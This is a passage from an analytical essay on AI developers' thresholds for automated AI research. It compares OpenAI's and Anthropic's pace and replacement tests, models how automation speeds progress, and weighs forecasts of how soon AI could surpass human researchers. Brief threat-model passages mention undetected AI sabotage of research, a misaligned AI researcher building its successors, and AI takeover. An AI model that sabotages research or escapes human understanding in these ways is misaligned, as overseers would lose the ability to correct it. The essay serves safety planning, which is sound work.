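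The essay contrasts OpenAI's multiple of 5 with Anthropic's 2, but the length of the wait for confirmation matters just as much. Once the pace reaches the required level, the progress made during the wait is the multiple times the wait's length. A fivefold test with a one-month wait would allow 5 months' worth of progress at the baseline pace, while a twofold test with a six-month wait would allow 12. OpenAI's test combines a high multiple with a long wait. OpenAI could shorten the wait by treating the first four-week generation as proof if it was confident of keeping up the pace, although the term "lagging indicator" suggests that it intends to wait for the months to pass.

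OpenAI could reply that the pace test is only a backstop. OpenAI's definition also includes a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, and meeting either test is enough to cross the threshold. If such an agent appeared before progress sped up fivefold, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the 30 months would never accumulate. The essay dismisses this indicator because it is met only once AI is better at research than the best people, and because OpenAI gives no benchmark for it.

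The reply shows that a delay of 30 baseline months is not inevitable, but its argument is much weaker if AI's skills are uneven. AI that carries out nearly all the research while people choose the direction might speed up progress fivefold without anyone calling it a superhuman scientist. OpenAI would then depend on the pace test alone. Its High level gives an earlier warning, but requires only extra security controls, not a halt. So the criticism holds for the point where OpenAI has promised to stop, though the framework as a whole gives more warning than the essay suggests.

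### Measuring a change of pace

The essay's other main objection is that nobody could tell whether the fivefold test had been met. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, a way to compare releases, or "several months". It cites the research institute Epoch AI, whose estimate of how long training algorithms take to double in efficiency has a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Recent gains have come largely from methods applied after the main training run, which are even harder to measure.

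This uncertainty would have been a serious problem for AI R&D-5. Anthropic's factor of 2.8 a year for algorithms corresponds to a doubling about every eight months. At the slow end of Epoch's range, the factor would be 1.8 and the threshold about 500-fold. At the fast end, the factor would be 6.3 and the threshold about 6,400-fold. The 1,000-fold threshold could therefore have been about two times too high or six times too low.

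The essay's further suggestion that even a fivefold acceleration might lie within the measurement uncertainty seems too strong, because Epoch's range spans only a factor of about three. Much of the error would also cancel out if a company measured earlier and later progress in the same way. A doubling is easier to miss. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, with the threshold of 2 in the middle. A lower pace threshold gives more warning, but crossing it is harder to distinguish from noise.

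When a measurement is this uncertain, it matters who judges the result. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's tracked categories without outside evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Several external organisations, the essay says, had tested that model's biological and hacking abilities. The essay proposes an independent body and a threshold based on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and may address some of these issues.

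### What pace tests catch, and how late

Despite these difficulties, a pace test directly measures how fast new capabilities arrive, which a replacement test can gauge only indirectly. It is not triggered if AI writes all the code but experiments still have to wait for chips, and it can be triggered if progress speeds up sharply while people still make a few important decisions. It also captures the combined effect of many small improvements that would not individually look like the automation of a job.

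The drawback of defining a threshold by speed is delay. To calculate a speed, a company needs at least two measurements taken some time apart. Progress also shows up in finished models, which adds to the delay. If researchers get a much better assistant in January, the ideas it helps them find may not appear in a new model until summer, by which time the assistant may have been replaced by a better one.

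Averaging makes the delay worse. Suppose the pace rises steadily from normal to three times normal over twelve months. A company that measures progress over that period will find that it made two years' progress in one, exactly the doubling in Anthropic's definition. But by the time it has this result, the pace is already three times normal. A safety margin of twelve months of progress at the normal pace would last six months at double pace, but it now lasts four at most. A shorter measuring period would give a more current figure, but it might include only one or two new models, so a single lucky result could trigger the threshold.

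The "expect" clause in Anthropic's definition is the only clause in these definitions that can remove the delay entirely, because it replaces a measurement with a forecast. To make that forecast, a company needs to know how much acceleration to expect from a given amount of automation.

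## How much automation produces a given acceleration

Automation speeds up AI progress in three steps. AI takes over some research work, so researchers get more done (researcher uplift). That makes algorithms improve faster, which in turn speeds up AI progress overall. The effect shrinks along the way because automation doesn't supply the compute that experiments and training runs need. Estimating the size of each step makes it possible to compare a threshold like "AI replaces a junior researcher" with one like "progress doubles".

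### A worked model

Suppose AI does a share of the research work instantly, and people still have to do the rest at their old speed. If AI automates half the work, people can spend all their time on the other half and finish twice as much, so the uplift is 2. If AI automates three quarters, the uplift is 4. In general:

uplift = 1 / (1 − share automated)

The share is measured in the hours that staff spent on each kind of work before they had AI.

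Suppose that labour and experiment compute matter equally to the search for better algorithms. If both doubled, algorithms would improve twice as fast. If only labour doubled, they would improve about 1.4 (√2) times as fast. The speed of algorithmic progress is therefore proportional to the square root of research labour, as long as compute grows at its usual rate.

Finally, suppose that half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute, as in Anthropic's example of a year in which both triple. Compute growth doesn't change, so:

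overall pace = ½ + ½ × algorithmic speed

| Share of work automated | Researcher uplift | Algorithmic speed | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 75% | 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 89% | 9× | 3× | 2× |
| 95% | 20× | 4.5× | 2.7× |
| 98.8% | 81× | 9× | 5× |

In this model, automating half of all research work speeds up progress by only about 20 percent. To double the pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. That takes nine times the labour, which is reached when people do only one ninth of their original work. Doubling is therefore a late threshold, though it may sound like the start of an acceleration. OpenAI's fivefold test comes later still, when people do about one eightieth of their original work.

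Most of the acceleration comes as automation nears 100 percent. Going from 89 to 95 percent automation adds more to the pace of research than going from zero to 75 percent. If a company automated its research at a steady rate, its pace would change little for a long time and then rise rapidly.

The model is least reliable near full automation, where the formula gives an infinite uplift. But AI takes time and compute to do its share of the work, and once people are no longer the constraint, the number of AI researchers a company can run limits progress.

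### How much uplift does a doubling take?

Cotra uses nearly the same model and estimates that doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up at Anthropic, and AI's part in it, are uncertain. Squaring those numbers gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9, and the worked model's figure of 9 is at the top of that range.

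The estimate rises to about 10 once the faster pace has lasted for several months, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Normally a company hires more people and buys more compute, which offsets the growing difficulty. When algorithms improve three times as fast, the difficulty also grows three times as fast, but hiring doesn't speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that each normal year of algorithmic progress makes further progress 20 percent harder. A company that doubled its pace with an uplift of 9 would need about 11 after three months and 19 after a year to keep that pace.

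In other models, the required uplift ranges from about 4 to 40. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives labour slightly more weight than compute, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.5 each, and attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms. Algorithms then have to improve only 2.5 times as fast for the pace to double, which takes an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would require uplifts of about 3.7 and 21 respectively. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around 8.

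Anthropic gave a far higher estimate in the April 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift of 4 that its staff had reported, or about 40. The company did not publish the calculation, but the worked model gives 39 if the exponent on labour is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about how much extra labour helps when compute for experiments stays scarce.

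| Estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace | Share automated, if the rest limits output |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.7 | 3.7× | 73% |
| Cotra, at first | 4–9× | 75–89% |
| Redwood Research, best guess | 5.3× | 81% |
| AI Futures Project | about 8× | 88% |
| Worked model | 9× | 89% |
| Cotra, after several months | about 10× | 90% |
| Redwood Research, labour exponent 0.3 | 21× | 95% |
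| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40× | 98% |

The uplift figures differ by a factor of ten, but the shares of automated work differ much less. In every estimate, AI does at least about three quarters of the original work by the time progress doubles, provided the remaining work limits output.

Later evidence makes the figure of 40 look too high. By autumn, Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift at about 12, and METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. With an exponent of 0.3, an uplift of 12 would produce only about 1.6 times the earlier pace. If the staff overestimated their uplift, the case against 40 is even stronger, because an even smaller gain in labour would have produced the same acceleration. The main way to defend the figure is to argue that something besides AI contributed much of the speed-up.

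### How scarce compute changes the conversion

Extra compute for experiments could account for part of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. If Anthropic did so in proportion to the uplift, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's estimate of 80 percent to less than half. In the worked model, algorithms improve three times as fast when the labour uplift multiplied by the increase in experiment compute equals 9, so an uplift of 3 is enough if experiment compute is also three times its usual trend. The pace of progress could then double with only two thirds of the work automated, although Anthropic would still have to judge whether automation was a substantial cause.

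If a company cannot get more compute, the worked model may be too optimistic. It uses a square root, which means that extra labour can always make up for a lack of experiments, with ever smaller gains but no upper limit. Many researchers doubt this. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, and most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One pointed to an existing backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

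Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. The square-root formula has an elasticity of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, with labour and compute still equally weighted, unlimited labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress, and the overall pace could never exceed 1.5 times the baseline, so a company could automate its entire research staff without reaching Anthropic's pace threshold. At 0.7, the overall pace could double, but only with a labour uplift of about 26. It could never rise much above 3 times the baseline, so OpenAI's fivefold test would never be met.

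*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on experiment compute alone, partly for simplicity. If that were literally true, no amount of automation would change the pace of algorithmic progress.

The acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against such extreme limits. Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, points out in *Updates from METR report* that progress there roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI, while growth in training compute did not speed up. But Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, as it would with an elasticity of 0.7. The doubling makes an elasticity of 0.5 hard to believe unless extra experiment compute caused much of it, but a cap of 3 remains entirely possible.

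### What eight times as much code implies

The worked model's first step also needs checking, because the work AI cannot do may limit people less strictly than that step assumes. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to infer researcher uplift from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else. If their other work strictly limited output, they could do at most twice as much of it and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that either much of the new code is unnecessary or researchers can substitute extra code for other work, for example by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

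Kwa therefore uses a formula in which code and other work are partial substitutes:

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. Kwa gets an uplift between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about this. If code is a poor substitute, researchers must have moved time out of coding and still written eight times as much code, so they must have become extremely fast at it, which frees up many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they must have moved more of their time into coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the same output.

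The estimate falls if AI automates lower-value work first. People check the code for a large training run far more carefully than a plotting script, so AI probably speeds up writing the script more. Allowing for this, Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.3 to 2.7.

The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold increase, which lowers the uplift to about 2. Some of the code may also have little value, such as code for a polished dashboard that nobody would have built by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it nearly worthless. The amount of useful code would then be only 2.7 times as large, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 on Kwa's formula.

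Kwa's central estimate of uplift is 2.5, and the inference that coding tools alone had brought uplift above 2 seems reasonable, though far from certain. In the worked model, an uplift of 2.5 multiplies the overall pace of progress by about 1.3. Kwa also estimates that reaching Anthropic's doubling threshold would require an uplift of only about 3.5, but this calculation leaves out progress from larger training runs. Under Redwood's formula, an uplift of 3.5 doubles the speed of algorithmic progress but multiplies the overall pace by only about 1.7.

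### Why people misjudge their own uplift

Instead of doing these calculations, a company could ask its researchers how much faster AI makes them, but the answer depends heavily on which tasks the question covers, because people change what they work on once they have AI. METR (2026) compares the gain on the tasks people would have done without AI with the gain on the tasks they choose now. The true gain in value should lie between the two. Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI tends to give too high a figure, because people do more of the tasks that AI has made faster.

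Suppose a team used to do 100 hours of work a week. AI now does 50 of those hours, plus extra tasks nobody would have bothered with, which would have taken people 400 hours. AI is doing 90 percent of the work, measured by the time it would have taken people. But if the extra tasks are worth almost nothing, the uplift is 2, not 10. This is one reason the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much research AI has automated. Anthropic says that share was already above 80 percent at the company in May.

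METR found this gap in a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. If those figures applied to an AI company's researchers, the worked model would give a pace of about 1.4 from the speed answer and 1.1 to 1.2 from the value answers. Even the value answers may be too high. METR examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see the resulting work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated their gain.

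People can also misjudge simple changes in speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. This shows that users can get even the direction of the effect wrong, though the tools have improved enormously since then and today's gains may be real.

Experiments, by contrast, can underestimate how much AI speeds up work. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the trial likely underestimated the gain. METR (2026) also used records of its own staff's work with a coding agent to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven people, but the estimate covers only the tasks they had given to the agent.

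"Ten times" can also be confusing because it can mean ten times the speed or ten times the people. Cotra's estimate of 10 describes researchers who do everything ten times as fast. A tenfold larger staff would achieve much less, because people have to coordinate and many steps must happen in order. The same applies to AI copies. If the value of extra researchers grew only with the square root of their number, it would take 81 copies of each researcher to match a ninefold gain in speed. If the copies can do only half of the work, the worked model caps the uplift at 2, however many copies a company runs.

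These distinctions matter when a company is close to a threshold. In the worked model, the 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported gives a pace of 2.2. If the true uplift is 6x, the pace is 1.7, which is less than double.

### Which threshold fires first?

Models will probably reach OpenAI's High level, which allows for gaps in a model's skills, first under almost any assumption. If an engineering assistant adds no more than a second researcher would, giving one to every researcher produces an uplift of at most 2 and a pace of about 1.2.

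Where a junior-replacement threshold such as AI R&D-4 falls depends on the order in which AI learns the work. Suppose AI learns to do everything juniors do before it can do much senior work, and staff spend half their time on tasks a junior could do. Replacing juniors then corresponds to an uplift of 2, well before progress doubles. People tend to imagine AI learning the work in this order.

AI may instead have a weakness that affects every job, such as misreading results or losing track of long projects. If it does 90 percent of the work at every level but not the rest, it can't fully replace even one junior researcher, yet the uplift is 10 and the pace of research slightly more than doubles.

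This gap resembles the one Anthropic described in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. Employees listed managing ambiguous week-long tasks and verification among the model's weaknesses compared with an entry-level researcher, and only one of 18 thought it could already replace such a researcher. Anthropic accepted that a model might dramatically accelerate progress without being able to replace most researchers, but considered this unlikely. It reasoned that so much talent and compute already goes into AI research that a dramatic acceleration would require either very broad abilities or extreme specialised ones.

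The worked model partly supports Anthropic, since no narrow skill can double the pace if the other work strictly limits output. However, an AI system can have very broad abilities and still lack something that every researcher needs. Kwa's evidence suggests that the limit is less strict than in the worked model. Under Kwa's formula, AI could provide Redwood's uplift of 5.3 by making coding 28 times as fast, without doing any of the other half of the job. Kwa considers a coding speedup that large unrealistic today, but the required speedup would be smaller if AI also gave some help on other tasks.

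The pace of AI progress normally doubles before AI replaces all human researchers. But if compute limits progress severely enough, AI can replace everyone without the pace ever doubling, and if ideas quickly become harder to find, the doubling and full replacement may happen together. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the effect of full automation when AI progress does not keep accelerating by itself. It compares how fast the research workforce grows before and after automation, and leaves out the one-off jump from having far more researchers. Davidson's best guess is that software would improve 3.3 times as fast and overall progress would be 2.1 times as fast, so a lasting doubling of the overall pace might require nearly full automation.

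| Assumption | Likely order |
|---|---|
| Worked model, AI learns junior work first | High; junior replacement; doubling; fivefold pace; full replacement |
| Worked model, AI has a gap that affects every job | High; doubling; then junior replacement, fivefold pace and full replacement close together |
| Compute caps the pace at about 3 | High; junior replacement; doubling; full replacement. The fivefold test never fires |
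| Compute caps the pace at 1.5 | High; junior replacement; full replacement. Neither pace test fires |
| Ideas quickly become harder to find | High; junior replacement; then a lasting doubling and full replacement close together |

Anthropic's current threshold is met by either a doubling in the pace of progress or full replacement of human researchers, and it covers all five cases. But the replacement test adds a warning mainly when compute prevents the pace from doubling, which is also when automation leaves the most time to respond. In the other cases, the warning depends on the pace test, and AI may already be doing most of the research by the time the pace doubles.

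## How much time separates a threshold from the danger point

The time a developer has left after crossing a threshold depends on what the danger point is, how much progress lies in between and how fast the developer makes that progress. Forecasters disagree about all three, and they often misunderstand each other because they have different danger points in mind.

### Candidates for the danger point

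*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists events that people may mean when they ask how much time is left, including the moment when humans are functionally out of the loop in AI R&D, a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover by AI. The last two come too late to serve as danger points, because precautions have to work before either happens. Four other candidates are more useful.

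The earliest possible danger point is probably self-sustaining acceleration, which begins when each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner, even without more compute. This harms nobody by itself, but every later danger then approaches faster. If this is the danger point, Anthropic's doubling threshold leaves almost no margin, because the company counts a doubling only if it seems likely to lead to more acceleration.

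Loss of human understanding happens when people can no longer follow the research well enough to notice a mistake or sabotage. It could happen well before full automation, since a manager can approve an experiment without understanding why an AI system proposed it. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that by Anthropic's count Claude "leads" more than 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. But people may still understand work they do not lead, and there is no agreed way to measure whether they do, so it is hard to date the loss of understanding.

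Forecasters more often try to date full automation or something close to it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an AI Futures Project forecast, uses a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a somewhat lower bar than full automation, because an AI team with a few weaknesses could still be the better choice. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put everyone in an extremely bad position. On this view, precautions have to work by the time AI takes over the research, even if the harm comes later.

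AI far beyond human experts could do severe harm directly. Lifland and colleagues' milestone for this is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. This is a reasonable danger point for new weapons but a late one for misalignment, because earlier AI systems would already have designed and trained it.

A developer whose pace doubled in the autumn of 2026 could have no time left or a year or two, depending on which of these candidates is chosen.

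### From baseline months to calendar months

To convert a margin into calendar time, add up the pace multiple over the months that pass. The margin is used up when the total equals its length in baseline months. A margin of 12 baseline months, which lasts 6 calendar months at a constant pace of 2, lasts only about 4.6 if the pace starts at 2 and doubles every six months. In that case, the pace after t months is 2 × 2^(t/6), and adding it up gives:

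baseline months used = (12 / ln 2) × (2^(t/6) − 1)

This reaches 12 when 2^(t/6) is about 1.69, which is after 4.6 months. By then, the pace is 3.4 times the baseline.

A constant pace of 2 removes half of the original year, and the further acceleration removes only about six more weeks. For a short margin, the pace when the threshold is crossed therefore matters more than how it changes afterwards. That starting pace is very uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3, and even if the pace never rose again, the same margin would last nine months at 1.3 and four months at 3.

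### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR's report, Cotra published the simplest forecast of what happens once the pace of AI progress doubles. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the main passage. Cotra observes that about a year's worth of AI progress took Anthropic from a modest speed-up to roughly double speed. If the speed-up keeps growing smoothly with progress, the next doubling should also require a year's worth of progress, which would take six months at double speed. The doubling after that would take three months, and the next one six weeks.

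These intervals add up to one year, by the end of which progress would in theory be infinite. Cotra doesn't expect infinite progress, since software can only become so efficient, but she thinks the limit is very far from where AI is now. She calls the extrapolation naive and concludes that it implies extreme superintelligence within a year.

The table compares this forecast with simpler assumptions, using a smooth curve through Cotra's doublings. All figures are calendar months.

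| Margin in baseline months | Pace stays at 1 | Pace stays at 2 | Pace starts at 2, doubles every six months | Cotra's shortening doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 60 | 60 | 30 | 13 | 11 |

It matters little whether the doublings come every six months or keep speeding up, unless the margin is longer than two years. A developer can therefore use Cotra's forecast to plan for the next few months without believing it will hold for the whole year.

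The premise of Cotra's rule is weaker than its arithmetic because it is based on a single doubling at one company, and the size of that increase is uncertain. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about it. If part of the doubling had causes other than AI, then AI alone has not yet doubled the pace, and there is less reason to expect another doubling within six months.

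### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

To allow for this, Lifland and colleagues take METR's rough guess that AI accounts for 80 percent of the current acceleration and estimate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level. They then use several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent pace continues without further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
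| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of tasks at each level keeps changing as it has recently | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per unit of capability | Each gain in capability adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Staff's own uplift estimates | Uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Full model | AI-driven pace is 1.7 in November 2026 and automation feeds back into progress | February 2027 (median) |

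"Research taste" means judgment about which experiments are worth running. The method based on research taste gives the later date if it accounts for uncertainty in its inputs.

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, yet they still put the milestone between eight and about twenty months away. In the research-taste forecast, for example, eight to ten months at about twice the baseline pace equals 16 to 20 months of progress at the baseline pace. If the pace doubled every six months instead of staying constant, the same progress would take roughly six months. The forecast of a short interval therefore depends mostly on how close AI already is to full automation, while whether the acceleration compounds matters much more for what happens afterwards.

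The full model gives a date of February partly because it usually assumes that AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. The date is later when Lifland and colleagues also require the AI-driven pace to have been only 1.2 in May.

All of the project's forecasters now think the milestone will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

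Several of the methods rely on the same estimates from METR or Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because it predicted less help from AI before that point. A few months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November below 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The model was so far off for November that it may well be wrong about February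 too, in either direction.

Other researchers had already criticised the model for depending too heavily on one hard-to-measure input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) warned that one parameter, which describes whether the length of tasks AI can complete will grow faster than exponentially, could move that model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model used more direct measures, such as uplift, and its date of about 2032 now looks late given the acceleration at Anthropic.

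Several people outside the project expect short intervals but are less confident. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50 percent. In a statement Häggström quotes, Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, puts the chance that companies will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three, and thinks it more likely than not within three years.

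Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months, because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels. A company doesn't need to understand deeply why a training method works if tests show that it does, so a system that tries many combinations of known ideas could make rapid progress. This argument seems right for small, quick experiments. But checking a proof takes very little computation, while some training methods can only be shown to work in large, expensive runs.

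### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

How fast AI goes from full automation to far beyond human experts depends on whether progress keeps accelerating once AI does the research. Davidson breaks this question down into a loop with three stages:

1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
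3. More effort makes AI more capable, and the loop starts again.

Suppose AI does all the research, compute stays fixed and AI software has just doubled in efficiency over six months. A company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Experiments still need compute, so under the square-root rule in the previous section, twice the labour produces only 1.4 times the research effort. If the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much effort, because researchers have already found the easier ideas, it also takes six months, so progress is fast but does not accelerate.

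Small changes at any stage alter the result. If better models are also better researchers, so that useful labour triples instead of doubling, total effort rises 1.7-fold, and the next two doublings take about five months and four months. But if labour only doubles and the next improvement requires twice as much work, that improvement takes eight and a half months, and progress slows even though AI does all the research.

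METR's findings changed Davidson's view of the first stage most. Quality-adjusted research labour at Anthropic seems to have grown quickly while capabilities rose by about two years' worth of normal progress. Davidson had expected that much progress to produce far less extra labour.

The evidence on the second stage is weaker. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show what happens at five or ten times the normal pace, when researchers have many more ideas to test on the same chips. They may also need larger training runs to find some algorithms, however hard they work at the current scale. METR foresaw no bottleneck, but only for the next twelve months, and it was not confident.

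Davidson thinks that research effort may produce somewhat more progress at the third stage of the loop than he had believed. METR found that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If AI did not cause the speed-up, then either progress became easier for a while or inputs such as staff and experiment compute grew faster. Easier progress would strengthen the third stage.

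Lifland and colleagues report that Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress alone can sustain the acceleration. Davidson is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that it can. He considers the evidence for accelerating progress real but not overwhelming, and writes that it "could still go either way". Even if software progress alone can't sustain the acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress much faster than today, so the time between a threshold and the danger point would still shrink.

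### Those who expect bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical of the loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which AI learns to use a fixed supply of chips and data so much more efficiently that the feedback continues through many orders of magnitude. This might produce ten years of progress in six months, an average pace multiple of 20. At that pace, a margin of 12 baseline months would last 18 days. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20 percent chance of this over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

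If compute limits the pace of research, it also sets a minimum length for any margin. If the cap is three times the baseline pace, which the evidence from Anthropic still allows, a margin of 12 baseline months lasts at least four calendar months and one of 60 lasts at least twenty, however many AI researchers a company runs. Under Cotra's extrapolation, the 60-month margin would last eleven calendar months. Bottlenecks therefore preserve long margins much better than short ones.

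Erdil and the AI Futures Project also seem to disagree about how far away full automation is. Patel gives Erdil's median as 2040. If progress continued at twice the baseline pace until then, full automation would be about 27 years of baseline progress away, compared with less than two years in the research-taste forecast. Erdil may mean all work, not just AI research, which would explain part of this gap, but no plausible difference in pace could explain all of it. A developer that shared Erdil's view could have more than a decade left before full automation after the pace doubled.

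However, the interval could be short even without much further acceleration. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that even if the doubling was a one-time jump, reasonable extrapolations put AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive domain as early as 2028 or 2029. The start of those years is 14 to 26 months away, which at double pace amounts to 28 to 52 months of progress at the baseline pace. If the pace instead doubled every six months, the same progress would take eight to twelve months.

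### How much warning each threshold gives

Combining these forecasts gives a rough comparison of thresholds. Suppose full automation comes 18 baseline months after the doubling, the middle of the range from the research-taste forecast, and AI far beyond human experts comes at 40 baseline months, the middle of the range implied by Linch's dates.

The replacement of junior researchers is harder to date. If AI learns junior work first, replacing them corresponds to a pace of about 1.2 in the previous section's worked model. In one version of the AI Futures Project's forecast, AI brought Anthropic to that pace in May 2026. AI would then have crossed the threshold about six months before the doubling.

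The table shows how many calendar months separate each threshold from AI far beyond human experts, under different assumptions about the pace after the doubling.

| Threshold | Pace doubles every six months | Pace stays at 2 | Bottlenecks return the pace to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior replacement | 16 | 26 | 46 |
| Doubling of pace | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Full automation | 4 | 11 | 22 |

The first column is close to what Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect. In that case, a threshold at full automation leaves about four months before the danger point, during which the pace of research rises from about 4 to more than 6. A threshold at doubling leaves ten months, but more than half of that time passes before AI has taken over the research. A threshold at junior replacement adds six months, a large gain because the pace is still low then.

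Davidson's uncertainty covers the first two columns and some cases in between. If the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself, full automation could still leave most of a year. A developer that cannot tell which column applies has to plan for the shorter time, since precautions ready in four months would also be in time if the danger took eleven months to arrive.

If bottlenecks are strong, even a threshold set at full automation might leave almost two years before the danger point. If Erdil's date of 2040 is right for AI research, the last column greatly understates the time left after the two lower thresholds, and both would be reached many years early. A developer would then have good reason to prefer a high threshold, but only if it was confident about the bottlenecks. Erdil himself allows a 10 to 20 percent chance of an explosive feedback loop within three years.

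The ranking of thresholds depends more on the choice of danger point than on the choice of column. If precautions have to work by the time AI takes over the research, a threshold at full automation leaves no time, one at a doubling leaves 6 to 18 months, and one at junior replacement leaves 12 to 24 months. If the danger point is self-sustaining acceleration, and that began with the doubling, only the junior replacement threshold would have come earlier, by about six months.

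The junior threshold gives this extra time only if AI can replace junior researchers before the rest. If AI lacks an ability that every research job needs, that threshold would give little more warning than one set at full automation.

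## Response time and the size of the safety margin

Ten months between a doubling of the pace and AI far beyond human experts could be plenty or far too little, depending on how long a developer takes to respond. A developer can also use its response time to calculate how far below the danger point to set the threshold.

The response time has four parts. A model may cross a threshold the day after an assessment, and the developer may not assess it again for some time. Evidence of the crossing takes time to appear. Managers then have to decide whether the evidence is good enough and how to respond, and their staff have to put the precautions in place.

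### How long each part takes

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a model crosses the threshold just after that date and the next report comes six months after the last, about seven months pass before a regular report covers it. Anthropic also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. But the 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so the rule speeds up reporting more than detection. Staff may well notice a crossing between reports, but a company that relies on its scheduled reports to detect one could take about seven months in the worst case.

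Replacement thresholds have the shortest wait for evidence. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and make a decision within about a month. Evidence for a pace threshold may take several months to appear.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve each risk report. When a report needs external review, the company sends it to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The two executives will usually have decided by then. Anthropic is working towards having the external review finish before the board's review, and may later require this. That would delay its response by about a month if the company waited for the board before acting.

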